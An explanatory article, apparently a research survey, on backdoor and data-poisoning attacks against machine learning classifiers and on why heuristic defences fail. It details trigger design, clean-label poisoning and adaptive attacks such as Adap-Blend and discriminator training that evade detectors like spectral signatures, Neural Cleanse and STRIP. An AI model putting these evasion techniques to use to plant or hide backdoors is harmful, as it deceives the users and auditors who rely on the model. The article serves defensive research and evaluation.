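# Why certified robustness against backdoor attacks is rare

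## Backdoor attacks and the two kinds of defence

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine learning model. The model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses or a phrase in a sentence. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A classifier learns from a training set of labelled examples, and its developer then measures how often it is right on a separate test set.

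The term "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means malicious code that lets an attacker into a system, for example through a password only the attacker knows. A reviewer can in principle find that code by reading the program. In a neural network, the backdoor is a hidden rule stored in the same numerical weights that produce the network's normal behaviour, so there is no separate code to find.

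### The BadNets attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example in *BadNets*. They attacked a common type of network that classifies MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 99.5% accuracy. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no unmodified image would set off the backdoor by accident.

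To plant the backdoor, Gu and colleagues picked training images at random, copied each one with the bright pixel added, and gave the copies a false label, for example labelling a 7 as an 8. They added the copies to the training set and trained the network, in some runs after adjusting settings such as the step size. Training adjusts the weights to fit all the examples. The original 7 and its copy differ only in one pixel and in the label, so the network can fit both only if its answer depends on that pixel. In the trained network's first layer, they found filters dedicated to recognising the trigger.

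They ran this attack for all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another. On clean images, the error of the backdoored networks was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and sometimes slightly below it. On images with the trigger, the networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In a more elaborate version, the trigger makes the network read every digit as the next one up. This network had an average error of 0.48% on clean images, compared with 0.50% for the honest network, and mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images as intended.

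The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. With a trigger the size of a Post-it note, the backdoored models classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the picture on the note. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

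### Why good test results reveal nothing

Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack like this. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

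where *f* is the trained model, *T* is the operation that adds the trigger, *x* is a test input and *y* its true label. The condition on the right leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, since the attacker gains nothing when the model calls a bird a bird.

An attacker can raise the attack success rate to nearly 100% without changing clean accuracy. If a clean model and a backdoored one agree on every input without the trigger, and a share *q* of natural inputs contains the trigger, their accuracies on natural inputs can differ by at most *q*. In the MNIST experiment *q* is zero, because the corner pixel is always dark in natural images. A larger test set doesn't help reveal the backdoor if the new images come from the same source as the old ones.

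Real backdoored models don't match honestly trained ones this exactly. In the traffic sign experiment, the model whose trigger was a picture of a bomb classified 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained model. But its average accuracy over all classes fell by less than three points, to 87.1%, so a user with no honestly trained model to compare it with would probably not notice anything wrong.

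### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only tamper with the training data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Against a face recognition system with a dataset of around 600,000 images, about 50 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. An insider on a data collection team could add that many, and so could an outsider who posts images online for an automated collector to pick up.

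An attacker who controls the training process can do more. Gu and colleagues describe a user who designs a network and sends it with the training data to a cloud company, which returns the trained weights. A dishonest company can alter the data, the training settings or the weights, as long as the result passes the user's accuracy check. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) show that an attacker with only partial control, who never sees the data or the finished model, can plant backdoors by changing just the code that computes the model's error during training.

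Finally, an attacker can supply a finished model, for instance by uploading it to a public repository. The user may have no trustworthy record of its training, and retraining it for a new purpose may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored American traffic sign model and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A model retrained in the same way from an original without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

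Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, divide the routes more finely, into six, including training shared among many participants and tampering after deployment. How much the defender still controls matters most for a proof. A defender who faces poisoned data can choose a training algorithm that limits the effect of a few bad examples, but someone who downloads a finished model cannot.

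### Evasion attacks and poisoning without a trigger

In an evasion attack, the attacker does not interfere with training and changes only the test input. The attacker usually computes a small perturbation that pushes one image over the model's decision boundary. Some patches fool a model on many images, and these look a lot like backdoor triggers. Gao and colleagues point out that the shape of such a patch depends on the model, whereas a backdoor attacker can pick any trigger and train the model to respond to it. Backdoors also tend to work more often.

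Data poisoning doesn't need a trigger. Some poisoning attacks make the model worse at everything, which the developer will usually notice in the test results. Others aim at one chosen input. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) added a single doctored image to the training set of a dog-or-fish classifier so that it would misclassify one specific test photograph, which they left untouched. They did this for 1,099 photographs and succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They note that the setting was favourable because they retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When they retrained a whole network, they needed around 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

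A backdoor attacker usually acts twice, once before or during training and once at test time. A guarantee that covers only changes to the test input assumes that the model has not been tampered with. If a guarantee covers only changes to the training data, it must still hold on inputs that contain the trigger, because those are the inputs the attacker cares about.

### Labels and triggers

BadNets is a dirty-label poisoning attack, which means that the poisoned examples carry false labels. Turner and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with only 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the set. But a person who looks at the data may notice the false labels, such as a frog labelled "bird".

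Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every label correct. Stamping the trigger on ordinary images of the target class mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the images in a class, the attack success rate was above 50% for only one class out of ten. If a model can already recognise a bird by its shape, training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the images slightly to make them harder to classify before adding the trigger. With that change, 75 correctly labelled images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes.

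A defence can't safely rely on clean-label attacks being weak. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes them as generally weaker than attacks that change labels, since they need more poison and succeed less often. But the clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022) works when poisoned images make up only 0.05% of the training set and the attacker knows only some representative examples of the target class.

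Triggers vary as well. A patch trigger replaces a few pixels with a fixed pattern. If *m* is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and *p* is the pattern, the triggered image is

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

A blended trigger spreads a faint pattern *k* over the image *x*, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ for some small α. The strength can differ between training and use. Chen and colleagues blended a pair of sunglasses into 57 training images at 20% strength and showed the glasses at full strength at test time, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

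An input-dependent trigger is different for every image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to generate these triggers. On CIFAR-10, the model assigned images with their own triggers to the attacker's class 99.3% of the time, but it still classified images with another image's trigger correctly 88.2% of the time.

A semantic trigger is a natural feature of the input, so the attacker doesn't need to modify anything at test time. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) used green cars as the trigger, which appear in 30 images in the CIFAR dataset. For text, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a model classify a review as positive whenever it mentioned a certain name.

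### Passing tests and having a proof

Most defences against backdoor attacks are heuristic. Their designers find something that known attacks have in common, build a detector or a repair around it, and test it against several attacks. The results are evidence only about the attacks tested. Several defences at the time searched for one trigger pattern that works on every image, so Nguyen and Tran designed triggers that change with the input, and their backdoored models got past those defences. Gao and colleagues concluded in their review that no single defence stops every type of backdoor attack.

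A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set can change a given prediction. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes the set by four limits: how many training examples the attacker may alter, and how far the attacker may change each example's content, its label, and the test input. The prediction must stay the same under every combination of changes within those limits, so the proof holds even if the attacker has read the defender's code. The certificate guarantees nothing beyond those limits, so a prediction certified against ten altered examples may change when eleven are altered.

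Testing can't provide the same assurance by brute force. If an attacker can alter any 75 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, there are about 10<sup>243</sup> ways to choose which 75, even before the attacker decides how to alter them. Each choice would require a new training run. A proof has to cover all of these possibilities at once, so it must rest on a mathematical property of how the model learns and predicts.

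The same thing happened earlier in research on evasion attacks, where stronger attacks repeatedly defeated published defences. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists many examples, including one study that defeated ten defences and another that defeated thirteen. Rose and Oprea attribute the rise of randomised smoothing to the weakness of those heuristic defences. This method averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. It yields certificates against small changes to test images, even for classifiers trained on very large datasets.

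Backdoor attacks have proved harder to certify against. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) attributes this to the attacker changing both the training and test data, since a single certificate must cover both changes together. Rose and Oprea found that the existing certified defences against poisoning were still limited to simple schemes, such as training many models on random samples of the data. There are many heuristic defences against backdoor attacks but few certified ones.

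## What heuristic defences look for, and how each assumption failed

A model with a backdoor must differ from one without, and every heuristic defence relies on an assumption about how. Some defences search the training data, and others examine the trained model or its inputs.

### Filtering the training data

The simplest defence against data poisoning, known as data sanitisation, is to throw out training examples that look unusual and train on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, including one that discards points far from the average of their class, one that discards points far from their nearest neighbours, and one that discards points that a preliminary model fits badly. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poisoned points amounting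 to 3% of the clean data. None of the existing poisoning attacks they tried got past the filters.

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the filters. A filter that measures the distance to a point's fifth-nearest neighbour will pass a point with several near-copies beside it, so they put the poisoned points in tight groups. Grouping doesn't help against a filter that uses class averages, but 3% poisoned data barely moves an average, so the attacker can predict which points will pass and search among those for the most damaging. With the filters in place, the attacks raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

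They also proved that grouping the poisoned points barely limits the attacker. For two common linear classifiers, if the filter's limits stay fixed, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned points can produce the same model with only two distinct points, one in each class.

These attacks aimed to raise the overall error of linear classifiers, not to plant a backdoor, and the attacker knew the clean training data and the test set. But the weakness doesn't depend on those details, because an attacker who knows a filter's rule can choose poison that satisfies it.

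### Looking inside the network

Filters on raw pixels fail against backdoors because ordinary images vary so much that a small trigger doesn't stand out, as Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They looked instead at each image's latent representation, which is the list of numbers that a late layer of the network outputs to describe the features detected in the image. The trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify it, which moves the poisoned images away from the clean ones in the representation.

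To use spectral signatures, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and then takes one class at a time. Let $R(x_i)$ be the representation of the *i*-th image in the class and $\hat{R}$ the average over the class. The defender finds the direction *v* along which the representations vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are $R(x_i)-\hat{R}$. Each image gets the outlier score

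$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\right)^2.$$

The defender guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, deletes one and a half times that many with the highest scores, and retrains from scratch. On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues could make a network misclassify more than 90% of triggered images by poisoning as few as 250 training images. Their filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the misclassification rate on triggered images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

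They also proved a condition under which the method works. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned representations have means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then deleting the points that lie furthest out along *v* removes essentially all of the poison. With 5% poison the two means must be about 11σ apart, and with 1% they must be about 24σ apart, so rarer poison has to stand out more for the result to apply. This is a theorem, but it isn't a certificate. The condition concerns where the poisoned images end up in the representation, and the attacker can influence that.

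*Activation clustering* uses the same layer differently. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) observes that a clean image and a poisoned one can get the same label for different reasons. The network labels a real bird "bird" because it detects a bird's features, but it labels a triggered plane "bird" because it detects a plane's features together with the trigger. The defender records the last hidden layer's output for every image in a class, compresses each output to 10 or 15 numbers, and runs k-means, which sorts points by distance into a chosen number of groups, in this case two. The defender hopes that one group will contain the poison.

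But k-means produces two groups even when the data is clean, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the defender needs another test to decide whether either group is poisoned. One test is to train a new model without one of the groups and have it label the images left out. If they are poisoned, it should give them their original labels. Another test is the silhouette score, which measures how clearly two groups separate. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried this score on triggers that worked on models nobody had attacked. The scores of clean sets and of sets with triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets scored among the highest.

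### Hiding the poison among clean examples

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both need poisoned and clean images to have different representations. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, showed that an attacker who controls training can remove most of the difference. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from an image's representation whether it contained the trigger. At the same time, they trained the main model to classify images as the attacker wanted and to make the discriminator fail. The main model minimises

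$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big),$$

where $H(x)$ is the representation, $B(x)$ is 1 if the image has the trigger and 0 otherwise, $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's error, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on hiding.

Tan and Shokri used a white square as the trigger, placed it on 5% of the training images, and tested two types of network on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. Filtering with spectral signatures and retraining cut the attack success rate to 1.5% or less when the backdoored model had been trained in the ordinary way, but left it between 89.9% and 97.3% when the model had been trained with the discriminator. After activation clustering, the rate was at most 1.9% for the ordinary model and between 74.3% and 96.2% for the model trained with the discriminator. In one case the clustering went from almost perfect to no better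 than random. These tests of clustering favoured the defender, because Tan and Shokri always removed the group with more poison in it.

Tran and colleagues, however, designed spectral signatures for a user who receives poisoned data and trains the network themselves, whereas Tan and Shokri had the attacker train the network whose representations the defender then examines. Tan and Shokri's result shows that a defender can't trust representations from someone else's model, but it leaves open whether an attacker who can only alter data could also evade the defence.

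*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) provided some early evidence that poisoned images could evade spectral signatures. It tested the defence on poisoned images without a visible trigger. The researchers specified which class contained the 100 poisoned images and let the defence flag 135 images. For most pairs of source and target classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) then introduced attacks designed to make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones in the network's representations, by altering only the training data. In an ordinary dirty-label attack, every image with the trigger carries the target label, so the network can learn to rely on the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues left the correct labels on some triggered images. To fit those images too, the network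 has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, which makes the representations of poisoned images more like those of clean ones.

The correctly labelled images also make the backdoor less reliable. To compensate, the attacker puts weak or partial triggers in the training data and uses the full trigger at test time. In Adap-Blend, which uses a blended trigger, Qi and colleagues cut the trigger into 16 pieces and added a random half of them to each poisoned image, more faintly than at test time. In Adap-Patch, they added one of four semi-transparent patches to each poisoned image and used two solid patches together at test time. Both versions had 150 triggered images with the target label, plus about 150 correctly labelled ones in Adap-Blend and about 300 in Adap-Patch.

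Qi and colleagues tested four filters on CIFAR-10, including SCAn and SPECTRE, two later methods that apply more refined statistics to the representations. The table shows what share of the images with the target label each filter removed.

| Filter | BadNets | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
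| SCAn | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was at least 62% for Adap-Blend and at least 93% for Adap-Patch. Activation clustering also struggled against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it, removing none of the poison from an ordinary blended attack and only a third from a clean-label attack. But SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in all six of the older attacks, so weak filters alone don't explain the failure against the new ones.

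Hiding the poison weakens the attack. Qi and colleagues tested Adap-Blend against SPECTRE with different numbers of correctly labelled images. With none, the attack succeeded 89.0% of the time before filtering, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. With 200, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, but the success rate before filtering fell to 74.1%. The attacks also became easier to detect when the number of images with the target label rose to 1,000.

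The poisoned and clean images also differed enough that someone who already knew which were poisoned could draw a boundary that partly separated them. Qi and colleagues left open whether poisoned data alone can remove the difference completely. Attackers who control training can plant backdoors that provably escape every efficient detection method.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has only a finished model can't filter its training data but can search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, does this for each class in turn. For a class *t*, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to *t*. With a mask *m* that marks the patch's position and a pattern *p* that fills it, the search is

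$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

The first term falls as the model assigns more of the patched images to *t*. The second term is the sum of the mask's entries, which is roughly the area of the patch, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The search produces a patch for every class, even in a clean model, because a large enough patch can always turn one class into another. The defender therefore compares the sizes. If $s_t$ is the size of the mask for class *t*, the outlier index is, up to a constant factor,

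$$A_t=\frac{\operatorname{median}(s)-s_t}{\operatorname{median}_j\,|s_j-\operatorname{median}(s)|}.$$

Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels and the median deviation from it is 10 pixels. A class that needs a patch of only 25 pixels has an index of 7.5, so the defender would suspect a backdoor targeting that class.

Neural Cleanse works if the trigger is the same on every image and much smaller than the patches that fool a clean model. The input-dependent triggers of Nguyen and Tran violate the first condition. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that the method can't find semantic triggers, since these aren't patches. They also show that an attacker can defeat it even with a small, fixed patch.

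The altered training code in this attack runs Neural Cleanse's search on the model while it trains, then penalises the model for misclassifying images that carry the patch found by the search. The model learns to resist small patches other than the real trigger, so the search can find only larger ones. In a test on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a nine-pixel trigger made the model label any picture "hen". Neural Cleanse easily found the trigger in a model with an ordinary backdoor, but in the model trained to evade it, the smallest patch it found was larger than the one for a clean model. That model's backdoor worked 99.94% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.9 percentage points to 68.2%.

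The same approach worked against SentiNet, which checks whether one region of an image also decides the model's answer on other images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov penalised the model for concentrating on the trigger more than it would on a normal image. The backdoor still worked 99.97% of the time, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

Gradient shaping limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise to each update. It relies on poisoned examples being rare, and it stopped an attack that poisoned 1% of the data. But the altered training code adds the backdoor to every batch, so the poison is no longer rare. The attack through the code succeeded 99% of the time with no further loss of accuracy.

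Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that their method can evade any known defence, but they tested it against only three. They argue that an attacker could evade three others (activation clustering, spectral signatures and fine-pruning) by adding a similar penalty. Tan and Shokri's results support that argument for activation clustering and spectral signatures.

### Screening inputs at test time

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, checks each input as it arrives. The defender blends the input with many randomly chosen images and looks at the model's predictions for the blends. A picture of a dog mixed with a ship, then a frog, then a truck should get varied and uncertain answers. If the input contains a strong trigger, the model gives the attacker's label almost regardless of the other image. Entropy measures the uncertainty:

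$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c},$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives class *c* for the *n*-th blend. With ten classes, the entropy is 3.32 bits if the model is completely undecided. If it puts 99% on one class and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.11 bits. The defender rejects inputs whose entropy is unusually low.

STRIP only works if the trigger overpowers whatever else is in the picture. Qi and colleagues built their attacks to defeat a different kind of defence, but the correctly labelled images in those attacks also weaken this effect. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested STRIP against several attacks on CIFAR-10. Judging by its published scores, STRIP caught about 99% of inputs with an ordinary square trigger, but only about 4% with Adap-Blend and 1% with Adap-Patch. Adding correctly labelled images that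 contain the square trigger was enough to reduce that trigger's detection rate to about 4%.

The pattern isn't entirely consistent. When Mo and colleagues combined correctly labelled images with a trigger that worked only on certain source classes, STRIP still caught about 95% of the triggered inputs on CIFAR-10. They don't explain why, and they tested STRIP as a competitor to their own defence, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. But a defender can't choose which of these attacks to face, and several of them went undetected almost every time.

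### Removing the backdoor from the network

A defender who can disable a trigger may not need to find it. Fine-pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes that some of a network's units respond only to the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes units that stay inactive, and then fine-tunes the network by training it a little further on clean data. Its designers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. Tan and Shokri explain that they added fine-tuning because an attacker can train a model to withstand pruning.

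Fine-tuning relies on the assumption that training on new clean data will overwrite the backdoor. Gu and colleagues' traffic sign backdoor partly survived retraining, but they retrained the network for a new task and had not pruned it first, so this result doesn't show that fine-pruning fails.

Neural Cleanse includes another pruning method. After reconstructing the trigger, the defender compares each unit's average activity on clean images, $\bar z_c$, with its average on triggered images, $\bar z_b$, and deletes units in order of $|\bar z_c-\bar z_b|$, largest first, until the backdoor stops working. Tan and Shokri gave this defence the true trigger, so that it didn't depend on the reconstruction. On one network trained to recognise German traffic signs, pruning removed an ordinary backdoor completely and reduced the model's accuracy by about 8%. On two of their four combinations of network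 and dataset, pruning failed even against the ordinary backdoor, because accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was gone.

Tan and Shokri's attack exploits the ranking's dependence on signal size. If a unit's activity is 100,000 times smaller, the difference between its two averages shrinks by the same factor, and the unit drops to the bottom of the ranking. They retrained the traffic sign network so that the units carrying the backdoor had very weak signals but the backdoor still worked. Pruning then deleted useful units first. Accuracy fell sharply, and the attack success rate rose because the backdoor's signal became stronger relative to the remaining signals.

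They also pruned the CIFAR-10 model they had trained with a discriminator. It was less resistant, and pruning eventually removed the backdoor, but by then accuracy had fallen to 20%, where random guessing would give 10%. Training a model to survive pruning took 1,000 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to get past the two filters.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Some recent defences still use the older methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process code. The attacks it studied succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses a version of the same score in federated learning, where many participants train a model together. It relies on the poisoned examples creating a dominant direction in the representation, the effect that Qi and colleagues suppressed.

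TED-LaST starts from the published attacks on separability. It extends Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), a method by some of the same researchers. TED follows an input through all the layers of a network. At each layer *l*, the defender ranks a set of reference images by their distance to the input and records the rank $K_l(x)$ of the nearest one from the class the model finally predicts. An image of a bird tends to be close to other birds at every layer. If a trigger makes the model classify a plane as a bird, the plane starts closer to other planes and moves towards the birds in later layers, so its sequence of ranks is different. TED learns the normal sequences from clean images of all classes and flags inputs whose sequences deviate from them.

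Mo and colleagues found that Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch also weakened TED. On CIFAR-10, their scores imply that it caught only about 57% of inputs triggered by Adap-Blend and 70% of those triggered by Adap-Patch. Sequences vary a lot between classes, so a triggered input could look normal when compared with all classes together but unusual when compared only with its predicted class, such as birds. TED-LaST therefore learns a separate standard for each predicted class and gives more weight to layers that clearly separate that class from the others. The defender needs some images known to be clean (200 per class in the main experiments) and accepts that the method will wrongly flag about 5% of normal inputs.

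With these changes, the share of triggered inputs caught on CIFAR-10 rose to about 93% for Adap-Blend and 91% for Adap-Patch. Mo and colleagues also built new attacks that combine the two tricks of Qi and colleagues, correct labels and partial triggers, with a third in which the same trigger leads to different labels depending on the image's original class or the trigger's strength. TED-LaST caught about 80% of the triggered inputs in the hardest of these attacks on CIFAR-10, and roughly 80% or more in every test on a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

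This is a clear improvement on the older defences, but if one triggered input in five goes unnoticed, an attacker who can try several times will still get through. How much a test like this can prove also depends on how hard someone tried to break the defence, and the new attacks combine known tricks without searching for poison that scores well on TED-LaST itself. An attacker who controls training could reuse Tan and Shokri's method and penalise the model for unusual sequences of ranks.

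The table lists the defences and the attacks that got past them. "Training data" in the last column means the attacker only needs to add or alter examples.

| Defence | Assumption | What broke it | Access the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filters on input features | Poisoned points look unusual | Grouped points chosen to pass the filter (Koh and colleagues; linear classifiers, no backdoor) | Training data, plus knowledge of the clean data and test set |
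| Activation clustering | Poisoned and clean images form two groups | Training against a discriminator (Tan and Shokri) | Control of training |
| | | Correctly labelled images with weak triggers (Qi and colleagues) | Training data |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned images lie far out in the direction of greatest variation | The same two attacks | Control of training, or training data |
| Neural Cleanse, detection | The trigger is fixed and unusually small | Training the model to resist other small patches (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) | The code that computes the error |
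| Neural Cleanse, pruning | Units that carry the backdoor change most when the trigger appears | Weakening the signals of those units (Tan and Shokri) | Control of training |
| STRIP | The trigger decides the answer even in a blend | Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, in tests by Mo and colleagues | Training data |
| Fine-pruning | Units that carry the backdoor are inactive on clean images, and fine-tuning erases the rest | Training the model to withstand pruning, which defeats the pruning step alone | Control of training |
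| TED | Triggered inputs take an unusual path compared with all classes | Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch partly evade it (Mo and colleagues) | Training data |
| TED-LaST | Triggered inputs take an unusual path for their predicted class | Not broken in its designers' tests, but it missed up to about a fifth of triggered inputs | Training data, in the attacks tested |

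## What an adaptive test can and cannot show

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, define it as an attack built by someone who knows the defender's strategy and tries to get round it. A full description must also state what the attacker controls (the training data, the training process, the finished weights or only the test input) and what the attacker optimises, such as the shape of the trigger.

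An attack is adaptive only in relation to a given defence. Qi and colleagues designed Adap-Blend to defeat filters that look for separate groups in a network's representations. A different kind of detector that catches Adap-Blend has passed a test against a known attack, not an adaptive one. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for example, tested its detector on nine attacks from a public toolbox at default settings. Some of the nine were adaptive, but against earlier defences.

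### Tested attacks and possible attacks

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks that a threat model allows, and let $s(a,D)$ be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*. A user who wants security needs to know the worst case,

$$s^*(D)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(a,D).$$

An experiment measures the success rate for a list of attacks $a_1,\dots,a_n$ from that set. The highest rate on the list can't exceed the worst case, so

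$$\max_i\, s(a_i,D)\ \leq\ s^*(D).$$

A test gives a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate, whereas a certificate gives an upper bound. If one attack succeeds 95% of the time, the worst case is at least 95%. But if every attack tested succeeds 1% of the time or less, an untested one could still succeed up to 100% of the time.

An adaptive test is more informative than a fixed list of attacks because someone has searched the set for a strong attack. But a search can fail either because no strong attack exists or because the searcher looked in the wrong place. The designers of a defence often run the search themselves, and they have little to gain from finding an attack that works.

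### How designers attack their own defences

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) is a defense against an attacker who supplies a finished model. The defender has about 2,000 clean images and makes two copies of the model. Gently fine-tuning the first copy on deliberately mislabeled images removes much of its ability to do its normal task but leaves the backdoor. Fine-tuning the second copy on correctly labeled images tends to weaken the backdoor. For each input, the defender takes the class the original model predicts and divides the second copy's confidence in that class by the first copy's. A low ratio suggests that the input contains a trigger.

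BaDExpert averaged an AUROC of 99.0% against twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

Xie and colleagues then designed an attack on BaDExpert itself. The attacker builds a version of the first copy and searches for a new trigger to use at test time, by minimising

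$$\mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x}),t)+\lambda_1\,c_B(t\mid\hat{x})+\lambda_2\|m\|_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is an image with the new trigger, *t* is the target class, $c_B$ is the first copy's confidence in that class and *m* is the trigger's mask. The first and third terms are the same as in Neural Cleanse's search, and the second helps the trigger avoid detection.

Their main results list an AUROC of 87.0% for this attack on a model with a BadNets backdoor, averaged over eight combinations of λ₁ and λ₂. The AUROC stayed at 99.8% or higher in the four combinations where λ₁ was 1. The table shows the other four, where λ₁ was 10.

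| λ₂ | Trigger size (sum of the mask) | Attack success rate before detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 20.8% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 16.6 | 61.8% | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 36.7 | 82.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.01 | 59.8 | 94.5% | 57.2% |

An attacker who doesn't mind a larger trigger would choose the settings in the last row, where detection is only slightly better than guessing. That trigger is equivalent to about 60 opaque pixels in a 1,024-pixel image. When Xie and colleagues started from a model with a blended trigger, one combination gave an attack success rate of 96.7% and an AUROC of 36.4%, which is worse than guessing. They published all these figures in an appendix and concluded that the attacker has to give up either effectiveness or stealth. This describes the trade-off fairly, but an average over good and bad choices is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve by picking the best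 one.

Xie and colleagues' threat model also allows stronger attacks than the tailored one, which changed only the trigger. Someone who supplies the model could train it so that a defender's fine-tuning on wrong labels removes the backdoor along with the normal behaviour. They tested four existing attacks that tie the backdoor to normal behaviour, including Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and the AUROC stayed above 95%, but nobody had optimised those attacks against BaDExpert. They state that their defence has no certified guarantee.

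*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents the adaptive-splitting defence, ASD, for developers who train a model on data that may contain poison. ASD divides the data into two pools during training. The model trains on both images and labels from the clean pool, but only on images from the other. The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class, and the developer then adds images that the model already fits well.

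Some clean images are hard to fit and look like poison by this measure. To tell them apart from poisoned images, the developer trains a temporary copy of the model on all the data, with labels, for one pass. The copy learns the trigger quickly, so its error falls much more on poisoned images than on hard clean ones. The developer then moves the images whose error fell least into the clean pool.

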